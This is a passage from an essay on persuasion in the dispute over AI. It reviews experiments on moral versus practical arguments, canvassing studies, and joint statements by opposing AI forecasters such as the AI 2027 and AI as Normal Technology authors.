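As one measure of willingness to compromise, the researchers in the third experiment asked participants to rate two imaginary candidates for mayor who shared their opinion of the hiring algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that did not fit that opinion, and the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Support for the uncompromising candidate was 0.22 higher among readers of the moral text than among readers of the neutral description, and 0.16 higher than among readers of the practical text. All three groups supported the compromising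 candidate about equally.

Participants also played a game for real money with someone who held the opposite opinion. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none. They earned money only if they chose the same policy, and a policy closer to one player's view paid that player more. People who had read the moral text offered their opponents less than people who had read the neutral description. The difference was small (0.16) but statistically significant (p = 0.038).

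The practical text made people no more generous in the game than the neutral description did. It also made their opinions more certain and more extreme. So a practical argument seems to avoid the hardening that a moral one causes, but it doesn't make people open-minded.

The moral texts in these experiments were not reframed arguments in the strict sense, because Kodapanakkal and colleagues did not pick readers who opposed the position and then appeal to those readers' values. They expected people who cared most about harm or liberty to respond best to the text about that value, but found no evidence of this. Although Kodapanakkal and colleagues did not show it, a reframed argument could well have the same side effect, since it also uses moral language. The effect might be stronger if the argument appeals to a value the reader holds deeply.

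All the texts also argued against a technology, so the experiments don't show what effect a moral case for building AI faster, such as Marc Andreessen's, would have.

A safety advocate's choice between moral and practical arguments depends on what supporters will be asked to do or accept. An advocate of mandatory testing for AI models could argue that releasing an untested model betrays the public, or that a failed release costs more than a test. If the pattern holds, both arguments would win similar support. A campaigner who needs people to march or sign petitions may prefer the argument about betrayal, because people with strong moral convictions are more likely to act. A negotiator settling how long a test may take would do better with the argument about cost, because supporters who see testing as a moral duty may treat any shorter test as surrender.

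Kodapanakkal and colleagues object to using moral arguments to bridge a divide, though they accept that making people's opinions harder to change can be worthwhile if the new opinion is the right one. Some people in the dispute over AI already say that no benefit or harm would change their view of some uses of it, and more moral argument might increase their number.

### What arguing does to the person who argues

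Moral language could also affect the speaker. Psychologists tested this in three experiments by asking people to argue for their own opinion in either moral or practical terms. In the second, 218 Australian students wrote for or against a rule limiting how warm people could keep their homes in winter. The students who wrote moral arguments did not, on average, become more extreme than those who wrote practical ones. But those who used more language about loyalty, authority and purity moved slightly further toward the side they had started on.

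The third experiment, in which 115 Americans wrote about immigration, did not reproduce that link. But the people who argued in moral terms were more eager to persuade others, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more confident that they would succeed. Everyone in the experiments wrote some kind of argument, so the moral task may have increased this eagerness or the practical task may have reduced it.

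These writers argued from their own values, whereas a person who reframes an argument argues from someone else's. A safety advocate who spends a week writing about freedom from government control might start taking that concern more seriously. Or the advocate might conclude that safety rules are right whatever values people start from, and that anyone who still objects must be arguing in bad faith. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

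### Asking about values before arguing

Feinberg and Willer describe abortion-rights canvassers who reframed their arguments in conversation instead of in print. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, by Kalla, Levine and Broockman, reports the experiment, which involved 52 canvassers from Planned Parenthood of Northern New England and 1,034 voters. According to KFF Health News, the canvassers worked the values they heard from each voter into a personal story. Joshua Kalla told the outlet that such stories seem to work about as well when the canvasser describes a friend's abortion as when they describe their own.

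The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed opinions about policy. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations found no effect on attitudes to abortion, so tailoring the appeal to the voter may explain the different results. But the two studies may have differed in other ways. The canvassers also both listened and tailored their appeals, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

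In *Listen for a change*, a 2025 experiment, trained canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans by video for about ten minutes about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened closely and without judgment to the participant's opinions. The paper reports that the story reduced prejudice and changed policy opinions, and the change was still there five weeks later. Listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think harder about the conversation, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

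The two experiments are compatible because listening had a different purpose in each. The abortion-rights canvassers used what they heard to choose their argument. In the immigration experiment, listening was a way of treating people well, and its effect on persuasion was tested separately from the story. Asking about values could therefore still help a speaker who uses the answers. The gain may be modest, as it was when Reinero and colleagues matched climate messages to each reader's measured top value.

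Other conversations have changed attitudes for longer than five weeks. Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. On immigration, arguments alone had no effect. When the canvasser and the voter also exchanged stories without judging each other, voters' attitudes became slightly more favorable and stayed so for at least four months. Most researchers on reframing have followed their participants for far less time.

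Listening might matter more in the AI dispute than these results suggest, because distrust of the speaker is one of the main obstacles there. But in the immigration experiment, listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser without making them easier to persuade.

These experiments still measured only the listener. Surveys of 150 paid canvassers in three American campaigns, two about immigration and one for Joe Biden in 2020, provide some evidence about the other person in the conversation. The canvassers, most of them strongly liberal, asked voters for their opinions and stories, and told stories of their own. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the canvassers' feelings toward Trump voters rose by 4.5 points, from 17.9, and toward Republican voters by 3.8 points, from 30.6. In the two immigration campaigns, canvassers typically answered the final survey between one and three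 weeks after their last conversation.

The researchers had no comparison group, so the canvassers might have warmed to Republicans anyway, though that seems unlikely because hostility between the parties was growing at the time. When the Biden canvassers said what had surprised them, about a quarter described an emotional connection with a voter, and about 7 percent reacted negatively.

The canvassers came closer to an exchange than anyone in a reframing experiment, although nobody asked whether they had become less sure of their own position. They also had little choice but to listen to the voter. A safety advocate who publishes an essay appealing to accelerationist values gets no response until after publication, and the replies are often written to win over an audience.

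### Opponents who wrote down what they agreed on

A few people who disagree about AI have tried to work out together where they differ. In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published a short essay in *Time*, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Ball, a policy writer, had opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California AI safety bill, and later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears that superintelligence will end in catastrophe, had supported the bill.

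They agreed that leading AI companies should tell the public when a system in development reaches a major new capability. They also agreed that the companies should publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow and their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and should protect employees who report dangers. They could agree on this without settling how likely a catastrophe is or how far governments should regulate AI. Neither had to borrow the other's values, since a person can want companies to disclose more out of fear of the technology or out of distrust of officials who act without good information.

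Ball is not a typical accelerationist, but he is closer to that camp than anyone else who has written a joint proposal with a prominent safety advocate. Two people also can't commit anyone else to their agreement, and David Sacks still attacked Anthropic over state AI rules a year later.

The most detailed joint statement came from a different set of opponents. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI quickly automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote *The missing quadrant* with Rishi Bommasani, published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. They argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

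Members of the two teams first debated each other in pairs, and each team criticized the other in writing. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has sections on why a middle ground is hard to find and on how hard it is to understand one worldview when committed to another. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Four are mainly about facts, such as whether advanced AI would spread slowly and whether people could control an AI system without aligning it. The other two concern how much attention to give to speculative or distant risks, which depends partly on values.

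In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The table shows some of what the two teams agreed on and what they left open. They use "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply.

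| Subject | What both teams accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of AI | Before strong AGI, industries will hand over tasks gradually | Whether strong AGI is likely within about ten years |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much a test score reveals about doing a real job |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, so it should not be the only defense | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
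| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an explosion in abilities or run into real-world limits |

They also agreed on policies such as independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers. They thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, which many accelerationists would be glad to hear from Kokotajlo.

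Agreement does not make a forecast right. Both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. That forecast already looks doubtful, because AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics during 2026.

Almost all of the joint article is about what will happen and what to do about it. The authors did not reframe their arguments to appeal to each other's moral values, and apparently did not need to, because they all wanted to avoid catastrophe and to see people benefit from AI.

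The article also shows how someone's mind might change. It quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Meanwhile, the *AI 2027* authors had moved toward their opponents' position. When they published the scenario, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By November, the dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. They attributed the change to events and a better forecasting model, not to the discussions.

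One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would change each side's view most. The two teams had not answered that in detail, though they were working together on measurements that would help tell the two futures apart. If both accept such a measurement before they know the result, that would be a stronger sign of an exchange than any list of shared opinions.

None of these authors wants AI built as fast as possible with few constraints. The article is therefore good evidence that a safety advocate can reason with a skeptic about the speed of progress, but weaker evidence about accelerationists.

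The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has hosted people closer to that position, including Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu explained to Patel in an interview why they thought AGI was still three decades away. In November 2026 Erdil took part in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. His median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029.

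Settling these factual disagreements would not settle what to do. Many safety advocates would regard a 20 percent chance of such an explosion within about two years as a strong reason to slow down. Someone who expected the explosion to go well, or who gave great weight to the benefits of automation, could accept the same estimate and want to press ahead. Appeals to values would be most useful after the two sides have agreed on a forecast.

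### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal is an example of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described an example from the 1940s, in which people with violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a shared list of human rights. They told him that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

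In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to a different divide over AI, between researchers who worry about present harms, such as discrimination, and those who worry about long-term dangers. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies that serve both, while each keeps its own view of which problem matters more.

The same approach could work between safety advocates and accelerationists. Unlike moral reframing, it doesn't require either side to give the other a reason. Each side can support outside audits for its own reasons and say so openly, as in the minority view of public justification. Because the discussion stays on the measure itself, it may also be less likely to turn the issue into a moral cause, although nobody seems to have tested this.

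Disclosure especially suits such an agreement because it produces evidence about the facts in dispute. If companies had to report each time a model gained a dangerous ability, both sides would learn something about how quickly such abilities appear and how well existing safeguards work against them. People who had agreed only on a reporting rule might then have reason to revise their forecasts.

But an agreement without shared reasons can break down when the agreed measure produces a result. Suppose both sides support an independent audit of a new model, and the auditors estimate that releasing it carries a 1 percent chance of a major disaster. A safety advocate who would accept a risk of at most 0.1 percent wants to block the release, while an accelerationist who would accept up to 5 percent wants it to go ahead. They agreed on the audit because they had not discussed how to act on its findings.

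Such agreements also tend to cover measures that require little sacrifice from either side. Disclosure is much easier to agree on than a slowdown, because publishing a safety plan takes a company some time, while a year's delay takes away what accelerationists want most. The details of a rule can also reopen the dispute over reasons. An accelerationist may welcome voluntary disclosure but oppose a legal requirement, because the official who enforces it could later demand more. To settle that, the two sides would have to discuss what each fears.
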